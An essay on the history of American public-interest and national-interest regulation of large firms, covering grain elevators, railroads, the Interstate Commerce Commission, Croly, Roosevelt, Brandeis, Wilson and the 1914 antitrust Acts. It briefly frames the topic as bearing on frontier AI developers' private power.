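# Public-interest and national-interest standards as checks on private power over frontier AI

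## What a public-interest standard is, and where the law of it began (to 1908)

A public-interest standard is a legal rule that judges a firm's conduct by its effect on the public as a whole, not only on its owners or customers. American states began applying such rules to big private companies in the 1870s, starting with grain elevators and railroads. The rules rested on an argument that large firms can limit other people's individual advancement, meaning their real chance to improve their position through their own work, skill or enterprise. A farmer with only one railroad in reach, for example, keeps only as much of the value of his harvest as the railroad leaves him, however well he farms. Reformers wanted the railroad held to a wider interest than its owners'.

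The same argument now concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They set the price of their models and decide who gets access, on what terms, and who loses it. Employers who buy their systems may need fewer or different workers. The developers lobby legislators, and voters ask their products political questions. Within any limits the law sets, the developers also judge for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release, although an accident could hurt people who never bought anything from them. Disciplining such a company means making it give up profit or control that it would otherwise have kept.

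A national-interest standard, by contrast, judges a firm by what the nation needs for economic strength or security, as the government of the day sees it. The Hepburn Act, formally the U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend an Act entitled "An Act to regulate commerce"* (1906), imposed both a public-interest duty and a national-interest duty on railroads. They had to charge just and reasonable rates, which protected the people who used them. In war or threatened war, they also had to move troops and military supplies ahead of all other traffic whenever the President demanded it, which did not benefit shippers as shippers.

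Some standards require an outcome, such as a reasonable freight rate. Others require a procedure, such as printing rates, posting them in the depot and giving notice before raising them. Anyone can check whether a railroad has posted its rates, but deciding whether 86 cents per hundred pounds is reasonable takes accounts, experts and usually a lawsuit. However, a railroad can follow every procedure and still charge ruinous rates.

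### Whether the phrase has any content

Critics have long objected that "the public interest" has no determinate content, so a rule built on it gives power to whoever interprets it. Shippers want low rates, bondholders want high ones, and each town along the line wants better terms than the next. These demands do not combine into a single interest. *Realizing the public interest*, an essay on the problem, was written by someone who had read hundreds of attempts, in many fields, to define policies that would serve the public interest, and had become less certain how to define it.

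The American journalist Walter Lippmann offered the best-known reply in 1955. He wrote that the public interest is what people would choose if they "saw clearly, thought rationally, acted disinterestedly and benevolently". The essay *What Is the Public Interest?* treats this as a workable definition. It adds that people who meet in learned societies feel a disinterested concern for something like the public interest, even when they cannot put it into words, and that nobody should define this feeling away as disguised self-seeking. That is a fair answer to the cynic, but it gives little help to an official who has to set a rate. Two benevolent and clear-sighted commissioners could still disagree about the price of moving flour to Atlanta, and nobody can observe what the public would choose if it were wiser.

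Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, gave an account in the 1960s that is more useful to lawyers. *The common good*, a chapter in a volume of essays for Barry, draws on it to separate people's net interests from the interests they share as members of the public. A cap on railroad rates for grain may leave a man who owns railroad shares poorer on balance, so his net interest is against it. But he also eats bread, and he gains from the cap in the position he shares with everyone else who eats. The sceptics are right that net interests almost never coincide across a whole population, but Barry's account does not require them to. It leaves open which shared position should count in a given dispute, and how heavily the owners' loss should weigh against it. Most of the law in this field concerns who decides these questions and under what constraints.

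A vague standard can therefore bind a firm if somebody competent applies it, and a precise one can bind nobody. Four questions help to tell which has happened:

1. Can the firm's managers tell from the standard what they must do?
2. Can outsiders see whether the firm is doing it?
3. Does a breach cost the firm more than it gains?
4. Who checks the enforcer, who may be idle, bought or simply wrong?

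### The only wharf in the port

The oldest duties of this kind fell on people who served travellers and traders. A common carrier is a business that must serve all comers on reasonable and equal terms, and English law treated ferrymen, innkeepers and wagoners in much the same way. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice, wrote in a treatise that a ferryman must be available at the proper times, keep his boat in order and take only a reasonable toll, or pay a fine.

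Hale's rule for wharves shows where the duty came from. A man who builds a wharf for his own profit may charge whatever he and his customers agree. But if his is the only wharf in the port, because the Crown licensed no other or the port is new and nobody has built another, his charges must be reasonable. The wharf is then "affected with a public interest", in Hale's phrase, and no longer purely private. In 1810 English judges applied the rule to the London Dock Company, whose warehouses were the only ones in the port where importers could store wine before paying import duty. The company owned the buildings and could have left the business, but while it held the monopoly it could charge only a reasonable rent.

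American legislatures at first had another means of control, the corporate charter. According to *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, an article in *The Nation* by the law professor Zephyr Teachout (2026), legislatures chartered early American corporations one at a time, by special act, often after a public quarrel over whether a corporation was needed to build a particular turnpike or run a particular bank. There were about 319 corporations in 1800. The charters were often corrupt favours for well-connected friends, so democratic reformers joined investors in pressing for general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met the requirements and paid the fee form a company. By the 1860s nearly every state had such a law. These laws opened business to more people, but they also removed the legislature's chance to ask each new company what the public would get in return.

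### Munn v. Illinois

Chicago's grain elevators were the first major test of whether Hale's rule could apply to a modern industry. These steam-driven warehouses lifted grain out of a railroad car or boat, stored it in tall bins and ran it into the next vessel. Each held between 300,000 and 1,000,000 bushels, and the harvest of seven or eight western states passed through them on its way east. In 1874 the city had fourteen such warehouses with about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled all of them, and every January the firms published the storage rates they had agreed on. Since nobody could keep each farmer's grain apart, the warehousemen mixed it by grade and issued receipts for the number of bushels stored. Merchants treated those receipts much like bank notes and presumed that a warehouseman, like a banker, was a man of high integrity, a presumption that American Heritage's history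 of the firm of Munn & Scott calls "quite unjustified".

Illinois's 1870 constitution declared grain elevators public warehouses. Warehouse managers in Chicago had to post a weekly sworn statement of the grain in store and the receipts outstanding, and anyone who held a receipt could inspect the grain and the books. In 1871 the legislature also required a licence and a $10,000 bond, and it capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each fifteen days after that. The elevators had been charging two cents for the first twenty days and half a cent for each ten days after that, so the cap cut the charge for storing a bushel for sixty days from four cents to three.

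Ira Munn and George Scott, who had built their elevator in 1862 with their own money, did not take out a licence and kept charging the old rates. A Chicago court fined them $100. An extra cent a bushel on 10,000 bushels would have covered the fine, and even the smallest of the big elevators held 300,000. But the statute also allowed a new fine of $100 to $500 for each further day of unlicensed trading, so continued defiance could become expensive. Munn and Scott appealed, arguing that the cap took their property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

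The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Munn and Scott by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois*. Oxford University Press's teaching notes on the case date the decision to March 1, 1877. Chief Justice Waite wrote in the opinion that property takes on a public interest when its owner uses it "in a manner to make it of public consequence". The elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed, which made them a virtual monopoly. The law applied to Munn and Scott even though they had built before it existed and no earlier statute was quite like it. An owner who disliked the control could leave the business. Waite also held that the legislature, not judges, should decide what price was reasonable, and that if it abused its power, "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

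Justice Field dissented, with Justice Strong. Field argued that if the community's interest in a business makes it public, then no business is private. By that reasoning, a legislature could set every rent in the state, because the community has a far greater interest in housing than in grain storage. It could also set the prices of cloth, machinery and books. He added that a tailor's shop would not become a public workshop because a constitution called it one. Field read Hale more narrowly, as requiring a reasonable price only for property that the owner had dedicated to public use or that carried some special privilege from the government, and only while the privilege lasted.

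Field was right about the wording, since "public consequence" covers almost any trade that succeeds. He said much less about the facts Waite relied on, which were that nine firms had agreed on one price list and there was no practical way round them. A tenant in Chicago, by contrast, could try another landlord. On its facts, *Munn* is a rule about bottlenecks, but its wording reaches any firm that matters to enough people. The majority never chose between these readings, so it left open whether the rule covers a company that everybody uses but that still has competitors. New York capped elevator charges in 1888 at five-eighths of a cent a bushel, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap after reviewing and reaffirming *Munn*.

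### Railroads, trusts and the first federal commission

Railroads posed the bottleneck problem on a larger scale. They competed for long hauls between big cities, but a farmer on a branch line usually had only one carrier. He paid more per mile than long-distance shippers, and large shippers also got secret rebates. Farmers in the Granger movement, a network of rural associations, won state laws against these practices in the 1870s. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, a short history printed with the text of the statute, calls the state commissions "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt". In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate traffic between states, which left most long-distance freight without a regulator.

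Congress filled the gap in 1887 with a law that regulated both outcomes and procedures. Every interstate rail charge had to be "reasonable and just". A railroad could not charge one customer more than another for the same service, or more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Railroads could not pool their traffic. They also had to print their rates in large type, keep copies in every depot, give ten days' notice of any increase and charge exactly what they had printed. An injured shipper could sue for damages and lawyers' fees, and a court could fine a wilful offender up to $5,000.

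Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the law. It was the first federal commission, meaning a standing body of officials with power to apply a broad standard to an industry case by case. It had five members, no more than three of them from one party. After the first, staggered appointments, members served six-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. None could work for a railroad or own its stock or bonds. The commissioners could demand any carrier's books and contracts. These provisions were a serious attempt to open the railroads to outside scrutiny and keep the enforcers honest, but the National Archives judge the law "not very effective", partly because some of its terms promoted competition while others penalised it. They count the annual reports that railroads had to file among its few successes.

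Three years later Congress tried a different approach to large firms in general. The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to combine in restraint of trade or to monopolise, and let the government ask a court to stop offenders and injured parties sue for three times their losses. Congress relied on restored competition instead of having officials set prices or supervise services. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 1 and the House by 242 to 0. Near-unanimity was easier because, as the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)* points out, Congress left "combination" and "monopoly" undefined, so judges had to define them. In 1895 the Supreme Court cleared the American Sugar Refining Company, which controlled about 98% of the country's sugar refining, reasoning that control of manufacture was not control of trade. The Act did not look dangerous to a very large firm until 1904, when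 the Court upheld the government's suit to dissolve a railroad holding company called Northern Securities. Dissolution was a serious threat to such a firm, whereas the maximum fine was only $5,000.

Meanwhile, the courts were weakening the railroad law. In May 1894 the Commission found freight rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to a group of southern towns unreasonable and ordered new maximums, such as 86 cents per hundred pounds for first-class freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta. The railroads did not comply, and the Commission went to court. Its counsel, George F. Edmunds, argued that nobody can order a carrier to be reasonable without naming a reasonable rate. He asked whether a railroad that overcharged by twenty cents had made amends if it took off five. Telling it only to be reasonable, he said, "would amount in substance only to a moral lecture". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his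 argument in 1897, ruling in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that Congress had let the Commission condemn past rates but not set future ones.

The justices did as much damage that year with another decision, which allowed courts to reopen the facts that the Commission had found. The railroads soon learned to withhold evidence from its hearings and produce it on appeal. According to Gordon (1986), in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, the Commission won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. Justice Harlan complained in dissent that his colleagues had left the Commission without authority "to do anything of an effective character".

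### What a regulated company may earn

Waite had told owners to seek protection at the polls, but the Court gave up that position within fifteen years. In 1890 it treated a denial of reasonable rates as an unconstitutional taking of a railroad's property, and in 1894 it struck down rates so low that they amounted to a taking, as *Fair Return on Fair Value* recounts. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Smyth v. Ames* that by then federal judges had a duty to review state-set rates and, if necessary, second-guess them.

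*Smyth v. Ames* (1898) gave the new doctrine its lasting form. The case began with an 1893 Nebraska law that capped freight rates within the state. Stockholders of three railroads, some of them in Massachusetts and some British subjects, sued four days before the law took effect. Justice Harlan, who had defended the Commission the year before, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court and struck down the caps. He wrote that a company may ask for "a fair return" on the value of the property it uses to serve the public, but that the public need pay no more than the service is reasonably worth. A railroad that had inflated its capital with fictitious stock could not charge shippers for a return on that stock.

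There is a good case for this, because a company cannot move its track elsewhere, and investors who expect the next legislature to take their return will not pay for the next line. The difficulty was defining "value". Harlan told judges to consider the original cost of the road, the cost of improvements, the present cost of construction, the market value of the stocks and bonds, and the probable earnings under the disputed rates, giving each whatever weight was just. Two of these are circular, since a railroad's share price and earnings depend on the rates the judge is testing. In a later rate case, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that there is no formula for finding fair value.

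Regulators did arrive at a formula for the step that follows, once somebody has settled the value. Rate-of-return regulation sets a utility's prices so that it recovers its costs and earns a fixed return on its invested capital:

revenue = operating cost + (allowed rate × capital)

Suppose a company has operating costs of $300m a year and plant valued at $1,000m, and the regulator allows a return of 8% on that value. The company may then collect $380m a year, including its $80m return, and the regulator sets prices expected to raise that sum. If the company persuades a judge that the same plant is worth $1,250m, the return rises to $100m and customers pay $400m for an identical service. That is why lawyers fought over valuation for decades. The formula also gives a company a reason to buy more plant than it needs, because its allowed profit grows with the value of its plant.

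The Hepburn Act of 1906 restored much of the regulatory power that the courts had taken away. After a complaint and a full hearing, the Commission could now replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum of its own, for up to two years. A carrier that knowingly disobeyed such an order forfeited $5,000 for each offence, and every further day counted as a new offence, so defying one order for a year could cost $1.8m. The Commission could also prescribe the form of a railroad's accounts and send examiners to inspect them, and the Act banned railroads from keeping any other set of books. It also made oil pipelines common carriers. From May 1908 railroads could no longer haul most goods they had produced themselves, which stopped them from favouring their own coal over a competitor's.

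Congress did not define a reasonable rate, which left the courts to apply the fair-return rule of *Smyth*, as *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* notes. A judge could still suspend or set aside any order the Commission made. A railroad manager in 1908 knew which accounts to keep and the daily penalty for disobedience, but he could not know what rate was lawful until the Commission had ruled and the courts had finished reviewing the ruling. Congress went on to copy this arrangement for one industry after another, although the political writer Herbert Croly had already objected in 1909 that a commission let officials and managers share decisions for which neither was accountable.

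## Croly, Roosevelt, Brandeis and Wilson on the trusts (1909 to 1914)

Croly (1909) raised that objection to commissions late in *The Promise of American Life*, in which he tried to explain why many Americans no longer believed they had a fair chance and asked what the national government should do about the trusts, the giant corporations and combinations that reformers blamed. Croly was a New York journalist who later founded the magazine *The New Republic*. Former President Theodore Roosevelt campaigned on a similar programme from 1910. Woodrow Wilson defeated him in 1912 partly by attacking that programme, and in 1914 Congress wrote pieces of both men's plans into law.

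### When the land ran out

In Croly's account, immigrants had come to the United States because they expected to keep what they earned, and for generations most of them prospered. So much farmland, timber and ore was unclaimed that a man pursuing his own profit was usually also helping to develop the continent quickly, which was what the country most needed. Americans concluded that private gain and public good naturally coincide, as long as the law gives nobody special privileges. Croly thought they were wrong, because the two had coincided only under temporary conditions. By 1909 private owners held most of the natural resources, and a newcomer needed capital, training or unusual ability to get started.

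Equal legal rights therefore no longer gave people equal chances. Croly compared the economy to a cross-country race in which everyone starts from the same line but some runners have had neither proper food nor training. An exceptional runner might still win from behind, but it would be absurd to say that the result depended only on the runners' efforts.

He also argued that fair competition becomes unfair over time, because the winners use their gains to secure further wins. The trunk railroads running from Chicago to the coast had room for more freight than shippers offered. A very large shipper such as John D. Rockefeller could therefore demand a secret rebate, and a railroad that refused lost his business. The rebate helped him ruin smaller rivals who paid the full rate. Croly did not treat Rockefeller as a villain, since both he and the railroads were trying to escape savage competition.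 But by 1909 the largest companies no longer needed rebates. The Great Northern Railroad, for example, owned the best iron ore lands still outside the United States Steel Corporation's control. It could have leased them to many small producers, but it chose U.S. Steel because one large tenant was simpler. This left independent steelmakers short of ore, however well they ran their mills.

Croly admitted that he had no absolute proof that the old system was breaking down, and said he would assume that it was. He gave no figures on whether a labourer's son was less likely to rise in 1909 than in 1859. His cases support the narrower claim that in some industries a capable newcomer could not get the ore, terminals or credit he needed. That is still a serious obstacle to individual advancement, and a law that only punished cheating would not remove it.

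### Why the government had to take sides

Croly thought the government could not act as a referee, as most reformers wanted. It must either accept whoever wins a contest or step in and change who wins, so it favours somebody either way. He preferred it to choose openly, like the bank at Monte Carlo, which does not pretend to play fair and writes the rules to its own advantage. He thought the nation should arrange the economic game so that the winners are the people most able to use their winnings for everyone's benefit.

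This is a national-interest standard in the economic sense, and Croly gave it some content. He thought the nation needed efficient industry and a wider distribution of what industry produced. It also needed steady turnover at the top, because an earned advantage should not outlast its usefulness. He believed that the financier J. P. Morgan and the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie had earned their power through real services, although the country had overpaid them, and that the heir to $50m had earned nothing. Croly wanted a graduated federal inheritance tax of up to 20%, since a rich man could avoid a state tax by moving to another state.

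Croly said less about who would judge the national interest and how anyone would correct a bad judgement. He conceded that even an able government would make serious and perhaps lasting mistakes, but argued that doing nothing was also a choice, and a worse one, and that a nation acting in good faith would learn from its errors. This assumes that officials can recognise an error and that the firms they have favoured will let them reverse it.

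Croly mostly had in mind advancement through a career inside a large organisation, and the person he hoped to help was not the independent farmer or shopkeeper of older American politics. In his last chapter he argued that a man becomes an individual by doing a particular job extremely well for its own sake. A man who merely makes more money than his neighbours has not become one, because he is doing what everyone else does, only with more energy. Croly thought that pay should eventually depend on the needs of a decent life, and that people should compete over the quality of their work. For the nearer future he pointed to the well-run corporation, which promotes a man because he does good work, and to labour unions, which he wanted the state to favour. He compared workers who stayed outside the unions to weeds that a gardener pulls up.

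### Regulating trusts like banks

Croly wanted Congress to repeal or revise the Sherman Act, which he saw as an expensive attempt to save small competitors. He argued that large corporations could afford the best machinery, plan every stage of production and cut waste. If a smaller rival could not stay afloat by his own efforts, "he should be allowed to drown". Croly wanted the law to recognise "semi-monopolistic" corporations, which dominated an industry without controlling all of it, and turn them into agents of "the national economic interest".

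Only the national government could do this. The Pennsylvania Railroad dominated politics in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, as the Southern Pacific did in California. According to Croly, railroads this large made the state commissioners their clerks. When the states did start to regulate seriously, a railroad that crossed six states could face six contradictory sets of orders, each from officials whose own state would bear only a fraction of the damage from a mistake. Croly wanted federal control of these companies to replace state control rather than add to it.

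Croly did not want a rate-setting commission to exercise that control. New York State had recently set up Public Service Commissions with power over the rates, service, mergers and new securities of the companies they regulated. He welcomed them as a sign that the public had noticed its own interest, but predicted that they would fail because of what he called divided responsibility, with the manager blaming the commission for meddling and the commission blaming the manager for not cooperating. He wrote that reformers "want it both ways" if they expect official control to leave private efficiency intact.

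He also gave a more specific reason. Running a railroad efficiently sometimes means hurting one town for the good of the whole system, for instance by changing rates so that trade moves to a better route. A private manager can do that, but a commissioner who has to face the injured town usually cannot. Commissions would therefore tend to protect existing patterns of trade, and industry would slowly become less able to change.

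Croly accepted the kind of supervision that already applied to national banks. A statute set out the conditions of safe banking, and federal examiners inspected the books and intervened only when a bank broke one of those conditions. The bankers made every business decision and were responsible for the results. Similarly, Congress would define which mergers and agreements were lawful and for what purposes a company could issue securities, and a commission would apply those definitions. Railroads would file their rates with the commission and explain any change. The commission could also investigate anything about a company's management or finances that Congress might want to know, but it could not set a rate or order new equipment.

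A manager under such a law would know what it required, which a railroad manager under the Hepburn Act did not. But the law would be hard to write, because legislators can set a bank's minimum reserve as a number and have no comparable number for a harmful merger. Croly himself had observed that legislatures turned to commissions because it seemed impossible to foresee every way in which a company might injure the public, yet he then asked Congress to foresee many of them.

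His treatment of rates is weaker still. He proposed to let the railroads set them, with perhaps a special court for unusually high or discriminatory rates, reasoning that a railroad's basic interest in developing traffic matches the interest of the places it serves. That is plausible where high rates would drive traffic away, but his proposal gives little protection to a farmer with only one railroad in reach. A court hearing the farmer's complaint would have to decide what rate was reasonable, just as the commissions did.

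### Taxing the profits of a near-monopoly

Croly proposed to deal with excessive profits by taxing semi-monopolistic corporations at a rate that rose with their return on capital. Beyond a certain point, most of any further profit would go to the public, and no official would need to approve prices. He declined to fix a scale, but suggested taking some share of all profits, rising to a half or three quarters, and exceeding three quarters only where a corporation earned more than about 20% on its capital.

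The illustrative schedule below applies to a company with $100m of capital and a profit of $25m. It leaves the first slice of profit untaxed, which Croly did not propose.

| Return on capital | Profit in this band | Tax rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6% | $6m | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to 12% | $6m | 50% | $3m |
| 12% to 20% | $8m | 75% | $6m |
| Above 20% | $5m | 90% | $4.5m |
| Total | $25m | | $13.5m |

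The company keeps $11.5m, and would keep only 10 cents of each additional dollar of profit. If its managers raised prices to take another $1m from customers, the owners would gain only $100,000 and might lose some of those customers for good. Croly expected managers in that position to prefer low prices, good service and steady growth.

But the same arithmetic applies to savings, so an engineer who cuts costs by $1m also earns the owners only $100,000. Croly accepted that the tax might weaken the motive for improvement at very high returns, but thought only a company with an almost complete monopoly would reach them.

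A further problem, which Croly did not discuss, is that the tax gives an owner who cares only about money no reason to charge less. The company always keeps some part of an extra dollar, so the price that brings it the most profit before tax also brings it the most after tax. The public gets a large share of the monopoly profit, but Croly's prediction of lower prices depends on managers caring about something besides money once the amount at stake is small. He believed that the best of them did, and that they enjoyed the work and the game as much as the prize.

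Croly's plan would have kept officials out of pricing, but they would still have had to argue with companies over how much capital each one had, because the tax depends on it. That question had tied up rate cases since *Smyth v. Ames*. If the company in the example persuades the tax office that its capital is $125m, its return falls to 20% and its tax to $11.25m, with no change in its business.

Croly acknowledged that no formula would "convert a purely selfish economic motive into an unqualified public economic benefit", and he offered the tax as a way to get through a transitional period. He reasoned that if a corporation kept its dominance for generations on these terms, its advantages must be permanent. It would then be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply the service more cheaply than several, and in his view the public should gradually take it over.

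Cities were already moving this way with their street railways and other local services. The city would own the permanent plant and lease it to a private company for a fixed term. The company would run the business without interference, and when the lease ended, the city would get any value the monopoly had gained as the city grew. Croly saw that a company might skimp on service to make quick profits, but thought city administrations too disorganised to run the services themselves. He wanted cities to fight companies that held permanent franchises and would not trade them for leases, by taxing them heavily and setting up competitors. Cities should also place these companies under commissions with a duty to interfere, which he meant as a punishment because he thought poorly of regulation by commission.

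He wanted the railroads to end up in the same position. The federal government would own the tracks, stations and terminals, and private companies would lease them, set their own rates and run the trains. The government might buy the property over several generations with a tax on railroad earnings, or exchange most railroad securities for government ones all at once. Under either plan the public would collect the monopoly's rising value. Shippers with access to only one railroad would still have to pay whatever rates it set. This gap recurs in Croly's programme, which did far more to claim the profits of private power for the nation than to protect the people who had to deal with it.

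### Roosevelt's New Nationalism

Roosevelt (1910) made a similar case in *The New Nationalism*, a speech he gave on August 31, 1910, at Osawatomie, Kansas, to 30,000 people at the dedication of a park in memory of the abolitionist John Brown. Princeton University Press, which reissued Croly's book in 2014, credits him with helping to inspire the speech's programme. Roosevelt had also influenced Croly, whose book had already endorsed what it called the Roosevelt-Taft policy of recognising large corporations and regulating them.

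Roosevelt told the crowd that industrial combinations resulted from an economic law that no legislature could repeal, and that attempts to prohibit them had largely failed. He proposed "completely controlling them in the interest of the public welfare" (speech reprinted in the White House's *From the Archives*, 2011). Individual advancement was central to his case. He said the aim of reform was to give every man a fair chance to go as far as his abilities could take him, without special privileges of his own or hindrance from those of others.

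Roosevelt wanted corporations to disclose their affairs. He also wanted a ban on corporate money in politics, because he thought the government could not control companies that helped choose its officials. Officials would supervise the issue of securities by every corporation in interstate business and check the figures against a physical valuation of its property. Companies that dominated meat, oil or coal would be controlled as closely as railroads. Directors would be personally responsible when their corporation broke the law. He also called for graduated taxes on large incomes and inheritances.

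Roosevelt and Croly disagreed about commissions. Roosevelt praised the Hepburn Act and wanted much larger powers for the Interstate Commerce Commission and for the Bureau of Corporations, a federal office that investigated companies. Like Croly, he held up the national banks as a model, saying that the public should be as sure of the railroads' conduct as it was of the banks'. But he praised bank supervision for its reliability, whereas Croly admired it for its limits. Yet later in the same speech, as the White House text records, Roosevelt complained that Americans suffered financial panics to a degree almost unknown in comparable countries. Examiners could confirm that each bank had obeyed the statute and still fail to prevent a panic from spreading through all of them.

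Roosevelt also applied a public-interest standard to private wealth. He said society should let a man gain a fortune "only so long as the gaining represents benefit to the community". He did not explain who would measure the benefit. Some listeners called the speech communistic or anarchistic, although he had promised the rich full justice and the protection of their property.

### Brandeis, Wilson and industrial liberty

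Roosevelt failed to win the Republican nomination in 1912 and ran for President at the head of a new Progressive Party, which promised a federal commission to supervise large corporations. The Democrats nominated Woodrow Wilson, the governor of New Jersey. Crane (2023) calls the 1912 election by far the most consequential for American competition policy to date. Wilson had a weaker grasp of detail than Roosevelt, and on September 27 he telegraphed Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who had spent years fighting railroad and banking combinations. He asked for "the actual measures by which competition can be effectively regulated" and said that explicit answers would undercut his opponents (Wilson, 1912).

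Brandeis distinguished between regulating competition and regulating monopoly. In an article reproduced in Brandeis University's *Louis D. Brandeis*, he wrote that those who favoured regulating competition, as he did, believed that competition could survive in every branch of private industry, and that nobody had devised or could devise a method of regulation that would remove the danger in private monopoly. He described the choice as one between "industrial liberty and industrial absolutism". Industrial liberty, for him, required freedom at work as well as good wages. In 1915 he told a federal commission on labour relations that without such freedom Americans might have every material comfort and still be a nation of slaves. By that standard, even a well-paid manager at U.S. Steel, whom Croly might have counted as a success, could lack industrial liberty.

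Brandeis accepted some price regulation. The Benton Institute's *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation* quotes him on the "radical difference" between fixing rates for railroads or similar public services and fixing prices in ordinary industry. He supported effective commissions for railroads and utilities, whether or not they were monopolies, but wanted the commissions to preserve competition wherever they could. If any other industry ever seemed to need a monopoly, he thought the people should own it. He and Croly therefore agreed on what to do with unavoidable monopolies but disagreed about how many there were.

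Croly and Brandeis disagreed partly about the facts. Croly thought size had made American industry efficient, while Brandeis, according to the University of Louisville's summary, thought the trusts had grown too large to run well. On the campaign trail, Wilson used U.S. Steel as an example. He said its makers had bought out Carnegie, the most efficient producer in the business, for several times what his mills were worth, and customers were now paying interest on the difference. He also said the company was gaining ground only in crude steel and losing it in finished products, where it had serious rivals. If so, it had grown by buying competitors rather than outperforming them. But these were a candidate's claims about one company, and Croly could have replied that its hold on the best ore would eventually matter more than the price it had paid for its mills.

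Brandeis and Wilson, though allies, saw the danger of size somewhat differently. Brandeis wrote of a "curse of bigness" and, as the Benton Institute's *Louis Brandeis* explains, counted the harm that monopoly did to democracy and individual opportunity as well as to the economy. Wilson said that he had no objection to a company that had grown large by making better goods more cheaply. He feared the trust that merchants and bankers had put together to escape competition, and the shared directors who linked it to others. He pointed out that the twenty-four men who controlled U.S. Steel were also officers or directors of 55% of the country's railways by value.

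Wilson's most lasting argument was that regulating the trusts would lead them to take control of the government. If officials told businessmen how to run their companies, he reasoned, the businessmen would have to get control of the officials or lose control of their companies. He pictured a partnership in which the government was the senior partner in name, but the trusts had the energy, the knowledge and most of the talent, and went on running the business. He noted that Elbert Gary, the head of U.S. Steel, had himself proposed federal supervision, and he doubted that Gary wanted anything that would loosen his company's grip. Brandeis made the same argument in New York in October. The journalist Paul Kellogg sent a report of the talk to the social reformer Jane Addams, who was supporting Roosevelt. According to *Paul Underwood Kellogg to Jane Addams, October 10, 1912* (Kellogg, 1912), Brandeis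 called the Progressives' promises to workers "merely a hollow superstructure" on a policy of regulated monopoly.

Croly had seen the same danger in state government, but he blamed it on the railroads being richer than the states that supervised them, and he thought a national government would be a match for them. Wilson replied, in effect, that the trusts already controlled the national government. Neither man could prove his case in 1912, because the federal commissions were young and researchers did not begin to measure the effects of regulation until the 1960s. But Wilson's argument also applies to his own programme. If the government were weak enough for U.S. Steel to capture as its regulator, it would also be a weak opponent in an antitrust suit. The best reply is that a lawsuit ends, so a prosecutor who breaks up a trust does not have to deal with its managers for decades afterwards,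 as a regulator would.

Wilson (1913) wrote in *Woodrow Wilson on the New Freedom (1912)* that "Freedom to-day is something more than being let alone" and that the law had to step in to give the individual fair play against the trusts. He wanted it to stop big companies from selling at a loss in one town to drive out a local rival while making up the money elsewhere, and from punishing shops that stocked a competitor's goods. He also wanted companies that controlled essential raw materials to have to sell them to everyone on the same terms. This last rule is close to the old duty of a common carrier, and it answers Croly's point about ore better than a ban on unfair tactics would. But Croly's broader warning that in economic warfare the fighting "can never be fair for long" still applied, so a government that tried to keep it fair would have to intervene constantly.

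### The two Acts of 1914

Wilson won with about 42% of the vote, while Roosevelt and the sitting President, William Howard Taft, divided most of the rest, so the election was hardly a clear verdict on the trusts. In 1911, after Roosevelt's Osawatomie speech, the Supreme Court had broken up Standard Oil and American Tobacco, which suggested that prohibition could be more effective than he had claimed. But the Court also held that the Sherman Act condemned only unreasonable restraints of trade, and businessmen and reformers complained that nobody could tell in advance which restraints those were.

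Congress responded with two statutes. The Clayton Act of October 1914 followed Brandeis and Wilson in naming particular practices. It restricted price discrimination between buyers (including the local price-cutting that Wilson had described), contracts that stopped a buyer of goods from dealing with the seller's competitors, and purchases of a rival company's stock. These three practices were illegal only where they might substantially lessen competition or create a monopoly. The Act also barred the same person from sitting on the boards of large competing companies. These rules served industrial liberty by protecting a shopkeeper's freedom to choose his suppliers and a new manufacturer's chance to sell to him.

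Other parts of the Act met demands from Roosevelt and Croly. Directors and officers who authorised a corporation's criminal breach of the antitrust laws faced up to a year in prison, much as Roosevelt had asked. Croly had complained that the Sherman Act treated unions and trusts as the same kind of conspiracy, and Congress now declared that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and that the antitrust laws did not forbid unions to exist. However, the Supreme Court read the union clauses narrowly in 1921. Companies also soon found a gap in the merger rule, which covered buying a rival's stock but not its factories, and Congress did not close it until 1950.

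The Federal Trade Commission Act, which Wilson signed in September 1914, owed more to Roosevelt. Wilson at first wanted a commission that would only collect information, but that summer he accepted a stronger plan drafted by George Rublee, a lawyer who had supported Roosevelt in 1912, and backed by Brandeis. The new Commission absorbed the Bureau of Corporations. It could demand reports from companies and publish much of what it learned, as both Roosevelt and Croly had wanted. Its five members served seven-year terms, under the same limit on members from one party as the Interstate Commerce Commission. It had no authority over banks and common carriers because other officials already supervised them.

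The Federal Trade Commission had no power to set prices, license companies or approve their plans, so managers kept the undivided responsibility that Croly prized. Unlike a body of bank examiners, it was told to prevent "unfair methods of competition", which Congress left undefined because it expected dishonest firms to invent new methods faster than legislators could list the old ones. A company might therefore learn that a practice was unfair only after the Commission had ruled on it, and in 1920 the Supreme Court decided that judges would have the last word on what the phrase meant. The Commission could not penalize a first offence. It could only order the company to stop, and if the company ignored the order, the Commission had to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. Neither statute included Croly's proposals to repeal the Sherman Act, tax profits and gradually introduce public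 ownership.

Congress did write the public interest into the Commission's law, but as a condition on when the Commission could act. Even when it had reason to believe that a company was competing unfairly, the Commission could issue a complaint only if a case would be "to the interest of the public". Brandeis, whom Wilson had put on the Supreme Court in 1916, explained this condition in a 1929 opinion for the Court. The Commission had pursued a window-shade dealer in Washington for trading under a rival's name. Brandeis wrote that the public interest had to be "specific and substantial", found that the case was essentially a private quarrel between two shopkeepers, and dismissed it.

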